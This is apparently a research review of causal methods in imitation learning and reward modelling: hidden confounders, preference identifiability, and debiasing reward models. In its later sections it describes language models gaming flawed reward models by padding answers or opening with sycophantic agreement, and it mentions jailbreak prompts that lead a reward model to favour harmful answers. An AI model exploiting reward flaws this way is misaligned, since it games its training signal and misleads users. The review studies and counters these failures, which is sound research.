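Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training. At each step, the learner predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals the action they would have taken, and training raises the probability the learner assigns to that action. The attempt continues from the learner's action, not the expert's. Because the learner chose its past actions without knowing the hidden facts, those actions carry no information about the facts in the training data, but the learner can still learn from their results.

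Recorded demonstrations can't provide such corrections. If the player gets two turns to open a box and the prize stays in the same place, every recording shows the expert finding the prize and opening the same box again. A learner that opens the left box and finds the frog has no recording to follow, whereas an expert watching it would say to open the right box next. Even if the recordings included every possible sequence, as they might with a fallible expert, the learner couldn't safely switch to another recording when its action differed from the expert's, because the prize might have been in a different box in that recording. More recordings would not solve this without assumptions about the hidden cause.

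DAgger also collects an expert's corrections on the learner's attempts, but it does so to cover situations missing from the demonstrations. Ortega and colleagues point out that its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. When the expert has hidden information, corrections remain necessary however good the predictions are.

Researchers have recently tested this kind of training on language-model agents. In Lauffer, Deng and colleagues' *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts to fix a software bug and a stronger model takes over at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one case, the stronger model found and fixed a bug that the student had failed to locate in 29 turns. The researchers kept only successful attempts and trained the student only on the stronger model's part. On SWE-bench Verified,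 a benchmark of real bugs, students trained this way solved more problems than students trained on complete expert demonstrations, by 14% at 7 billion parameters and 13% at 32 billion. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), which also mixes the two models' actions within an attempt, reports gains over both imitation and reinforcement learning for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

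Both papers attribute the gains to reducing covariate shift. In Lauffer and colleagues' experiment, the stronger model receives the same transcript as the student, with no indication that another model wrote the earlier steps. The stronger model may have knowledge the student lacks, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information. The results therefore support training on the learner's own attempts, but don't show that self-delusion was the problem.

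An expert isn't always necessary if the learner can observe the results of its actions. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a predictive model on its own actions removes these delusions. In the game with two boxes, about half of the learner's recorded guesses reveal a frog, so opening a box no longer predicts a prize.

Retraining also corrects a related error, in which the hidden cause is the demonstrator's skill. In Douglas and colleagues' example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and starting with a diamond but choosing a heart later always loses. The best first move is a diamond, since the player can then guarantee a win. But among random players who win, only a third started with a diamond, because most who did so chose a heart later and lost. A model trained on random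 players and asked to imitate a winner therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. If it is repeatedly retrained to imitate its own winning games, it starts with a diamond half the time, then two thirds, then four fifths. This could be one reason language models become more capable when trained further on their own outputs.

### When imitation can match the expert

Hidden causes don't always prevent successful imitation. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give an exact condition for when imitation is possible in tasks with one action. They call the expert's performance imitable if the observed data determine a policy that matches the expert's distribution of outcomes in every causal model that fits the graph. The learner doesn't need to observe the outcomes or know the scoring rule.

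The test deletes the arrows out of the action, then checks whether some set Z of variables that the learner can observe before acting d-separates the action from the outcome. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by choosing each action with the probability P(action | Z) found in the demonstrations. If none exists, no policy determined by the data will match the expert in every model that fits the graph.

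Their example uses drone footage of motorway traffic. The footage shows the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver can see. The graph is:

positions → tail light, acceleration, outcome

tail light → acceleration, outcome

acceleration → outcome

This graph fails because, after we delete the arrow from acceleration to outcome, the path acceleration ← tail light → outcome remains open, and the learner can't observe the tail light to block it. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which the position and the tail light each independently take one of two values, and the driver should accelerate only if the values match. The driver always succeeds. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time in each position, seemingly at random, and a learner that copies this succeeds half the time.

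If we remove the arrow from tail light to outcome, the graph passes. The tail light then affects the outcome only through the driver's reaction, and the recorded positions block every remaining path. The learner still can't tell why the driver accelerated in a particular case, but for any given positions it accelerates as often as the driver did, which produces the same distribution of outcomes.

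A learner can also use other observations to make up for a missing one. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a driver who responds to car horns and a learner without a microphone. The positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with a full view can match the driver. In the paper's numerical example, removing the side cameras reduces the learner's success rate from 100% to 50%.

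For tasks with several actions, Kumor and colleagues test the actions from last to first, assuming at each step that the learner will also take the later ones. An early action can fail the test by itself and still do no harm if later actions make its effects irrelevant. Bareinboim and colleagues adopt this condition in their 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning. The condition is sufficient for behavioural cloning to match the expert, and necessary if the learner can use everything observable that comes before each action. They simulated 10,000 random models of a graph in which a later action can repair an earlier error. The average gap between the learner's performance and the expert's was 0.04% when the condition determined the learner's inputs, and 0.26% when the learner used all available observations.

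### Doing better than the expert

Behavioural cloning also copies the expert's mistakes. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers what reward the expert might be pursuing and looks for a policy that earns more of it. In an example by Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver keeps a good distance from the car in front 90% of the time and fails otherwise because of operating errors. A clone fails just as often, but a learner with only the information that keeping the distance is good can choose the right action every time.

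Hidden causes can mislead this method too. If the driver responds perfectly to an unrecorded tail light, every recorded action leads to a good outcome. A learner could conclude from the data that any policy would succeed, but in this example every policy that ignores the tail light succeeds only half the time. Bareinboim and colleagues give a stricter version of the graphical condition under which the data determine the effects of the learner's policies.

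*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to longer tasks, including one in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The expert knows which way the robot faces, while the learner has only a compass. Wind disturbs the compass and also affects the robot's progress. The compass reading is a collider between the wind and the robot's true direction, so using it as an input creates a misleading association between the expert's actions and success. When the wind changes, a learner that relies on the compass steers the robot into walls.

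Methods that didn't use the causal graph had success rates near zero. The new methods, which exclude the compass, achieved 90% of the expert's success rate on average. An earlier causal method reached 89% in a medium-sized maze but only 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, because small errors accumulated. The maze fails the test for imitability because the robot's direction remains hidden, but the new methods come close to the expert because the other observations contain enough information to navigate. They also assume that the designer knows the graph, that influences last for a limited time and that the causal structure stays the same from step to step. The researchers designed the confounding themselves, so the results don't show how often a real designer would know which input to exclude.

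### Using history and random actions

A learner may be able to infer some of what the expert knew. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between hidden causes that the expert can see and those that nobody can see, which only add misleading noise to the demonstrations. Its method uses the history of a task to infer what the expert could see. In the game with two boxes, a learner that has found the frog knows where the prize is, but it has to infer this from what it found in the box, not from its own choice.

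Demonstrators can also make their records more informative by sometimes acting at random. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, study this in tasks where several agents must coordinate and their intentions are hidden. They replace a share σ of the demonstrators' actions with random ones and train a model to predict what happens next. The model's errors under new policies fell as σ rose. Across 1,240 trained models, when σ was held fixed, the accuracy of a model's learned causal graph made no difference to these errors, although a graph did help when agents could see only part of the environment.

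A little randomness may not be enough, as the box example shows. If the expert opens a random box with probability σ, the recordings show a prize in 1 − σ/2 of cases. With σ = 0.2, opening a box still appears to lead to the prize 90% of the time, and the figure falls to the correct 50% only if every choice is random. If the recordings also mark which choices were random, the learner can estimate the effect from those alone, even if there are few of them. But the demonstrators must be allowed to make mistakes on purpose, which may be unacceptable on a real road.

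## What must be assumed to learn from human preferences?

Learning from demonstrations requires somebody who can do the task. When a good result is easier to recognise than to produce, developers can instead train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. The language model trained against it produces answers that no labeller has seen, so the reward model has to predict what people would choose if shown them, based on their choices among the answers they happened to see.

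Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), and people prefer y to y′ with probability

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−t</sup>)

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its probability rises to 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

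### A comparison as a small experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe each comparison in the terms of a clinical trial. The treatment is the prompt X together with the two answers Y and Y′. The outcome is the label L, which is 1 if the person prefers the first answer and 0 otherwise. Every person has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every possible treatment, meaning the choice they would make if they saw those texts. Three assumptions connect these potential outcomes to the data:

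- Consistency: the recorded label is the choice that the person would make for the texts they saw, so L = L(X; Y, Y′).
- Unconfoundedness: the texts a person sees are independent of what that person would choose.
- Positivity: every combination of a prompt and two answers has some chance of appearing.

The derivation takes two steps:

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L(x; y, y′) | x, y, y′] = E[L | x, y, y′]

The first step assumes unconfoundedness, meaning that the people who saw these texts would choose as everyone else would, and positivity, meaning that there are such people. The second step assumes consistency. Under these assumptions, if 73% of the people who saw two answers preferred the first, then 73% of the whole population would prefer it too.

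Inverting σ turns this percentage p into a difference in rewards, log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1 for 73%. Only the difference is identifiable, so rewards of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 103 and 102. Each prompt can have its own shift because labellers never compare answers to different prompts. The rewards can still identify the best answer to a given prompt. But a score of 5 for a medical answer and 3 for a legal answer doesn't show that the medical answer is better, and a developer can't use one cut-off score to decide which answers are good enough to send.

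The three assumptions identify only the percentages. Converting these into rewards depends on the Bradley–Terry model, which may be wrong. For example, no set of rewards can reproduce the circular preferences that Frauen and colleagues mention, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Users who write their own prompts

Unconfoundedness easily fails when the people who judge the answers also wrote the prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics and like detailed, technical answers.

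Some invented numbers show the size of the problem. Half of a chatbot's users are experts. Whatever the question, experts prefer a detailed answer to a short one 90% of the time, and other users do so 30% of the time. Experts write 80% of the technical prompts and 20% of the everyday ones. For technical prompts, the data show a preference for detail of

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

If the developers assigned prompts to users at random, they would find

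0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

| Prompts | Share written by experts | Prefer detail in the data | Prefer detail with random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 80% | 78% | 60% |
| Everyday | 20% | 42% | 60% |

A reward model trained on these data would give the detailed answer a lead of 1.27 on technical prompts, although its lead in the whole population is 0.41. On everyday prompts, the model would score the short answer higher. It would learn that the right amount of detail depends on the question, even though each person's taste for detail in this example is the same for every question.

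The 78% figure is still correct for the people who now write technical prompts. Frauen and colleagues use a framing that targets this kind of figure. They treat only the pair of answers as the treatment, and the prompt as a confounder, because it influences both the answers the language model generates and the choice between them. The difference between 78% and 60% matters once different people start asking the questions. If the chatbot's owners offer it to students new to a technical subject, it will give them detailed answers, and 70% of the time they would have preferred the short one.

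If developers record who is an expert, they can correct for the confounding as in the recommender's log, or give each group what it likes. Either approach requires a stronger form of positivity, often called overlap, under which each kind of user has some chance of seeing every combination of texts. If only experts wrote technical prompts, developers could not learn from the data what other users want from the answers.

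### Features instead of texts

Positivity is hopeless for free text if we take it literally. There are far too many possible prompts and answers, and usually at most one person judges any particular combination. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about features of the texts, such as topic, length, tone and factual accuracy. Latent sufficiency says that the reward depends on the texts only through these features. Latent positivity says that every combination of features has some chance of appearing. Together with consistency and unconfoundedness, they give

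E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | z<sub>x</sub>, z, z′]

where z<sub>x</sub> stands for the features of the prompt, and z and z′ for those of the two answers. To predict the choice between two new answers, it is enough to look at past choices between answers with the same features.

The prompt's features have to be included because they change which answers people like. A summary should be more concise than a story, for instance. If the topic only added the same amount to every answer's reward, it would cancel out of the comparison.

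The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A long list of features makes it less likely that something relevant is missing, but it also means that some combinations, such as complete but succinct answers or informal answers about work, will hardly ever occur. If two features always occur together, no number of comparisons can show which of them people like. In practice, developers don't have such a list, so the reward model must learn the features from the texts, and it may pick up features that merely correlate with what people like, such as length or formatting.

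### Training on correlated features

In their first experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label each pair of answers. The reward models were trained only on the texts and the labels. The four training sets each contained 15,000 comparisons and differed in how strongly an advantage in truthfulness correlated with an advantage in instruction-following.

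The researchers tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation, and on comparisons where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who tested only under training conditions would see accuracy fall by less than two points, but it falls by almost seven on the conflicting comparisons. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what developers would get from using the dataset unmodified.

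Only comparisons in which the two qualities conflict show how people weigh one against the other. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution, such comparisons make up half of the data at a correlation of 0, but only 14% at 0.9. Because some conflicting comparisons still occur, unlimited data would solve the problem, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call it statistical rather than a failure of identification. Even with uncorrelated training data, accuracy is 4.8 points lower on the conflicting comparisons, probably because their two answers have more similar rewards and are harder to rank. Correlation in the training data widens this gap to 9.8 points.

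### When the labeller's aim goes with the prompt

The second experiment concerns confounding and uses Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has two parts. In one part, labellers chose the more helpful answer. In the other, the prompts mostly try to provoke harmful behaviour, and labellers chose the more harmless answer. A labeller's aim is therefore correlated with the type of prompt. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, added artificial labels that judge each part by the other part's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to vary how often the aim matched the type of prompt, from half the time (no confounding) to always (as in the original data).

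They compared three reward models, all of which were told the labeller's aim. The base model receives the aim as one more input. The second model first extracts features from the text without knowing the aim, then passes them to one of two separate scoring networks, one for each aim. The third, the adversarial model, adds another network that tries to guess the aim from the extracted features. Training minimises

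error in predicting choices − λ × error in guessing the aim

with λ set to 1, while the added network tries to guess as well as it can. The features are thus under pressure to say nothing about the aim. Since the aim goes with the type of prompt, this discourages the reward model from using the type of prompt as a substitute for what people value.

| Aim matches prompt in training | Base model, mismatched cases | Two scoring networks, mismatched cases | Adversarial model, mismatched cases | Adversarial model, matched cases |
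|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 67.9% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 68.4% |

Without overlap, every model falls below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model helps most when mismatched examples are scarce but present. When there are none, it does slightly worse than the base model, so a better design could not make up for the missing data. Its accuracy on matched cases rises as the confounding gets worse, so in an ordinary test on similar data, the most confounded dataset would look at least as good as the others.

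If people with different aims also tend to ask for different things, such as stories or summaries, the adversarial penalty pushes the model to ignore the difference between those requests, even where it affects which answer is better. The method also requires a record of each labeller's aim, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge developers usually lack.

### What can replace the assumptions

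Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their assumptions as sufficient but not strictly necessary. Other kinds of data can make up for some of them.

One possibility is to use data from several environments. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that such data can identify the features that matter to the reward, up to a reversible recoding, without anyone having to list them. Among other conditions, the environments must differ only in the misleading features, and the reward must depend on the relevant features in the same way everywhere. Suppose long answers are usually accurate on one platform but not on another. If people on both platforms value accuracy equally, comparing the platforms shows that length was only correlated with what people value. But if one platform serves experts and the other beginners, preferences themselves differ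 and the theorem doesn't apply.

Randomly assigning prompts removes the confounding by users' aims. In the invented example, it would reveal the 60% figure even if nobody recorded who was an expert. But beginners would have to judge answers to specialist questions, and might judge them badly. Random assignment also leaves the features of the answers as correlated as before. To separate them, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature. This requires a language model that can change, say, an answer's tone and nothing else.

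Labellers can also explain their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, so a reward model that relies only on colour makes no mistakes in training. Given a small red box and a large blue one, it could choose the small one. Latent positivity fails completely here, but a labeller can explain that they preferred one option because the robot picked up the large box.

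The method uses a language model to turn the labeller's reason for a choice into a direction in the space where the reward model represents the robot's behaviour. It splits each representation into a part along this direction and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain the choice and limits how much the remainder can contribute. Under distributional shift, the resulting reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained by the baseline methods.

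A reason doesn't guarantee identification, however. If size and colour go together in every example with the same reason, the reward model can still learn to represent redness along the direction for "large". The method has more evidence for separating the two when the same reason recurs in tasks where the colours vary. It also depends on people reporting their actual reasons.

### When labellers disagree

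Randomizing the prompts doesn't remove the differences between people. In the example, the 60% figure is an average over two groups and describes neither of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, including differences between labellers, differences in their instructions, and their momentary errors.

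They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on US university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour answers without it, which helps the majority slightly and hurts low-income students badly.

Suppose that 20% of the students have low incomes, and that mentioning the grant costs each of the others 1 unit of utility. If it is worth 20 units to a low-income student, the average effect of mentioning it is

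0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2

If it is worth only 2 units, the average is −0.4, and leaving it out is better. In both cases 80% of the students prefer the answer without it, so the comparisons are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons. Their model assumes that each person in a given context always picks the answer with the higher utility, so a single choice does not show how large the difference in utility is.

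They also prove that a standard reward model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, provided that the model is flexible enough and the data cover all pairs of answers equally. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each answer by how often people prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of the time against either rival. B wins 40% of the time against A but always against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the data, it would have ranked A first. The majority could also put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%.

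The Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. This condition fails for the grant because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most advice.

If designers can't recover average utility, they can still look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one score, and measure how much of the variation in scores the text explains. In one version, the text explained 89% of the variation for the helpful part of HH-RLHF and 77% for the harmless part, but only 53% for the two combined. The ranges are also useful for safety. On jailbreak prompts, which are written to get round a chatbot's safeguards, another version of the reward model preferred the harmful answer 32%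 of the time. Penalising answers with wide ranges reduced this to 13%, and the model judged helpfulness as accurately as before.

A wide range can mean that people really differ or that they answer carelessly, and anonymous choices don't separate the two. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three situations that all produce an even split between two answers:

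- Everybody has the same weak and changeable preference.
- Half of the people firmly prefer one answer and half the other.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice.

A developer might average out the disagreement in the first case, personalise the chatbot in the second and ask a better question in the third. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous choices identify only the average preference. They also prove that the rest can be identified by adding an option to abstain, which reveals how many people have no preference, and by asking the same people twice, which reveals how much of the disagreement is lasting.

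The example of experts and other users shows how the second addition works. With random prompts, two different users disagree about a detailed answer 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Experts contradict their own earlier choices 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time, and other users contradict theirs 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. The difference between 48% and 30%, 18 percentage points, comes from lasting differences between people, and the developer can measure it without knowing who the experts are. The calculation assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first choice, the developer will overestimate the lasting differences.

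*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of estimators. None of them can reliably estimate how much preferences vary without information about who gave which label, but pairs of labels from the same person are enough.

### How much of the reward remains undetermined

Preferences from a single, consistent labeller may still fit several reward functions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this ambiguity in multi-step tasks, where the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state, the action and the next state. They ask which reward functions would remain indistinguishable however much data was collected. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all these functions lead to the same result, such as the same optimal policies.

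| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of behaviour | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Rewards for unreachable steps, and potential shaping |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | All of the above, and at least the scale of the rewards |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among possible next states |

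Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the weight on the next step's reward. Each step cancels what the previous step added for reaching the current state, so the optimal policies don't change, much as adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best.

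Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more mistakes when two rewards are close, so the error rate shows how far apart the rewards are, while error-free choices show only their order. Suppose a labeller always prefers outcome C to B and B to A, and an agent can have B for certain or an equal chance of A and C. If the rewards of A and B are 0 and 1, the gamble is better when C is worth 3 but worse when C is worth 1.5. The order is the same in both cases, so the agent can't tell which option is better. Noisy comparisons have this advantage only if the noise has exactly the assumed form and there are enough repetitions to measure every error rate.

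These results concern a fixed environment, and the last row of the table becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal chance, and an expert's behaviour shows that its average reward is 5. The rewards for the two states could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or any other pair that averages 5. If the action always leads to the first state after deployment, its reward could therefore be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward is effectively unconstrained wherever the effects of actions have changed. Comparisons of recorded episodes avoid this ambiguity because they show which state followed, but they give no information about steps that could not happen in training.

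Data from several environments can help here as well. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two small grid worlds with the same true reward but different layouts. Teaching a learner in the first leaves an ambiguity that can make it fail in the second, while teaching it in the second produces a reward that works in both.

### A causal constraint on values

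When several reward functions fit the data, a learner needs some further principle to choose among them. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes one that connects what people value to what causes what. The ordinary causal Markov condition concerns probabilities. Once we know a variable's direct causes, other variables tell us nothing more about it, except for its own effects. Vassend's version swaps causes and effects. It uses the extra value that x adds once y is given:

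u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Under the condition, once we know a variable's direct effects, its extra value doesn't depend on any other variable, except possibly its own causes.

In Vassend's example, an antibiotic influences whether a patient's symptoms ease and whether the patient has an adverse reaction. A risk factor also influences adverse reactions. Once we know that the symptoms eased and there was no reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of having given the drug. If researchers discovered that the risk factor doesn't cause reactions, it should stop affecting the drug's value altogether.

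Vassend derives the condition from three premises. First, once we know a variable's direct effects, its more distant effects don't change its extra value. Second, an intervention leaves values unchanged in the parts of the graph that it doesn't touch. Third, the value of an intervention depends on other variables only through its effects. The graph must also include every shared effect of its variables. For example, if orange juice and a medicine together have a nasty side effect, and the graph omits it, the value of the juice may seem independent of whether someone takes the medicine.

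Under this condition, total value is the sum of the values of each variable given its direct effects. In the example, a good recovery contributes 100, a short stay in hospital 0, relief from symptoms 10, the absence of a reaction 0, and the antibiotic itself 5, which makes 115. If doctors start preventing adverse reactions by other means, only the term for the antibiotic needs reassessing. The sum also reduces the number of judgements a person has to make about their values. The full example has eight yes-or-no variables, so valuing every combination separately would take 256 judgements, while the sum needs at most 64.

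Vassend suggests using the condition to narrow down the possible rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, but doesn't test this. A learner would need the causal graph, including the shared effects. The condition also describes how people's values should fit their causal beliefs, and labellers' values may not fit them that way. If a labeller's choices depend on a risk factor that causes nothing, a reward model constrained by the condition will predict those choices less well than an unconstrained one. Its designers will then have to decide whether the labeller made a mistake or values the risk factor itself.

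## Do reward models built on causal ideas resist misleading correlations?

When a reward model has learned to favour length because better answers tend to be longer, a language model trained against it can raise its score by padding its answers. It has no need to tamper with the reward model, because the flaw is in what the reward model learned. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this with a hidden variable, user engagement, that influences both quality and length:

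quality ← engagement → length

In the simulation, people care only about quality, but the reward model measures quality with some error. Simple numbers show why it turns to length. Suppose that quality and length each equal engagement plus independent noise, and that engagement, both noise terms and the measurement error all have a variance of 1. The best linear prediction of quality is then

0.6 × measured quality + 0.2 × length

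The reward model gives length some weight because length is a second clue to engagement, and hence to quality. If the model measured quality perfectly, it would give length no weight. More data of the same kind would not change the weights. But once a language model learns to pad its answers, three extra units of length add as much to the score as one extra unit of quality.

The simulation also includes a causal reward model, which uses statistical adjustment to remove the weight on length. This is correct in the simulation, which was built so that length has no effect on preference. With real answers, some of the association between length and preference is legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words are informative, and that the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

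However, a reward model that ignores length to resist padding should do slightly worse on data like its training data. In the numerical example, measured quality and length together explain 70% of the variation in quality, and measured quality alone explains 67%.

### Measuring what a reward model responds to

The obvious check for length bias is to compare the average scores of long and short answers, but the difference is misleading if the long answers are also better. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, instead define a reward model's response to an attribute as an average causal effect:

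E[R(x, Y(1)) − R(x, Y(0))]

where R is the score, x is the prompt, and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. The two versions must be identical in every other way. Only one of them exists, so the researchers ask a language model to write the other, changing the attribute and nothing else.

Language models don't follow this instruction exactly. In one test, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how a reward model responded to the initial vowel, which should not matter. The language model changed the opening as instructed, but it also corrected the typos. One review received these scores:

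| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with its rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2, but the typos cause the difference. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero, because neither has typos. Across the dataset, the estimate from a single rewrite became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

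Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting gives the right average if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first condition fails if the language model becomes more formal whenever it lengthens an answer and more casual whenever it shortens one. The second fails if a typo lowers the score more in a long answer than in a short one. The instruction also has to make sense for the text. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, the language model produced the phrase "frustratingly square".

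For several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave a much larger effect of length than double rewriting did, so much of their apparent length bias came from correlations in the evaluation data. One of these models was meant to correct another's biases, including length bias. By the causal measure, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still finds length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right).

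### Penalising dependence on a named attribute

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) want a score that would have been the same if an attribute Z, such as length, had been different. Training for this directly would require counterfactual texts, and they consider it very hard to turn an answer of length 100 into its exact counterpart of length 50. They therefore enforce statistical independence between the score and Z, which requires no edited texts. In their causal graph, any score that meets the original goal must also be independent of Z.

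Training sorts the answers into bins by length and minimises

error in predicting choices + λ × differences between the bins' score distributions

Wang and colleagues point out that independence is necessary but not sufficient. If quality and length have a common cause, it isn't even necessary. In the numerical example, a score equal to true quality ignores length but still correlates with it. Forcing the score to be independent of length gives something proportional to

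measured quality − 0.5 × length

which penalises long answers. The problem disappears if we compare only answers of equal quality, since independence then requires a weight of exactly zero on length. A second version of the method comes closer to this by applying the penalty separately to the answers people chose and the ones they rejected.

In their test of sycophancy, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer 20% of the time. The researchers trained language models against each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. With a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 93% of the prompts. The first version of the penalty reduced this to 63% and the second to 20%.

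The second version is not always better. In one experiment, the researchers selected film reviews so that every positive one mentioned a particular topic. When the topic was music, the second version removed more of the resulting bias than the first, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74% to 56%. The first version raised it to 88%.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also starts from named attributes, including length and the number of paragraphs, but intervenes when the reward model is in use instead of during training.

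### Training on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, specify what should matter instead of what should not. They assume that the true reward depends only on the question and a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. This dependence must also stay the same if other people label the answers or another system writes them. Their method, Crome, adds new comparisons to the training data in four steps:

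1. A language model lists the causal attributes.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or degrade one attribute at a time, and the better version gets the label "preferred".
3. Pairs of answers, both original and edited, are matched with an unrelated question and labelled as ties.
4. A filter keeps the new pairs that a standard reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The third step works because a short answer about vaccines and a long one are equally useless to somebody who asked how to bake bread. For these pairs, training minimises

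−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference in scores. The expression is smallest when the scores are equal. However, a flexible reward model could satisfy this by ignoring length only when both answers are off topic.

A theorem covers an idealised version in which each edit changes only one causal attribute. Part of the error in the learned reward grows with √(log(k + ℓ) / m), where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of misleading ones and m the number of edited examples. If k is small, going from 100 misleading attributes to 10,000 requires only about twice as many examples to keep this term the same. The theorem assumes that causal attributes don't influence misleading ones. In practice they can, since making an answer clearer may also make it longer. Srivastava and colleagues use the ties partly to counter this.

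They compared Crome with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models favour the better of two answers, a version of Crome with 9 billion parameters scored 87.8%, against 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for the standard model. These models judge two answers together. When the models scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry model, Crome led RRM by only 2 points and did worse on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). Crome also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording that preserve an answer's meaning.

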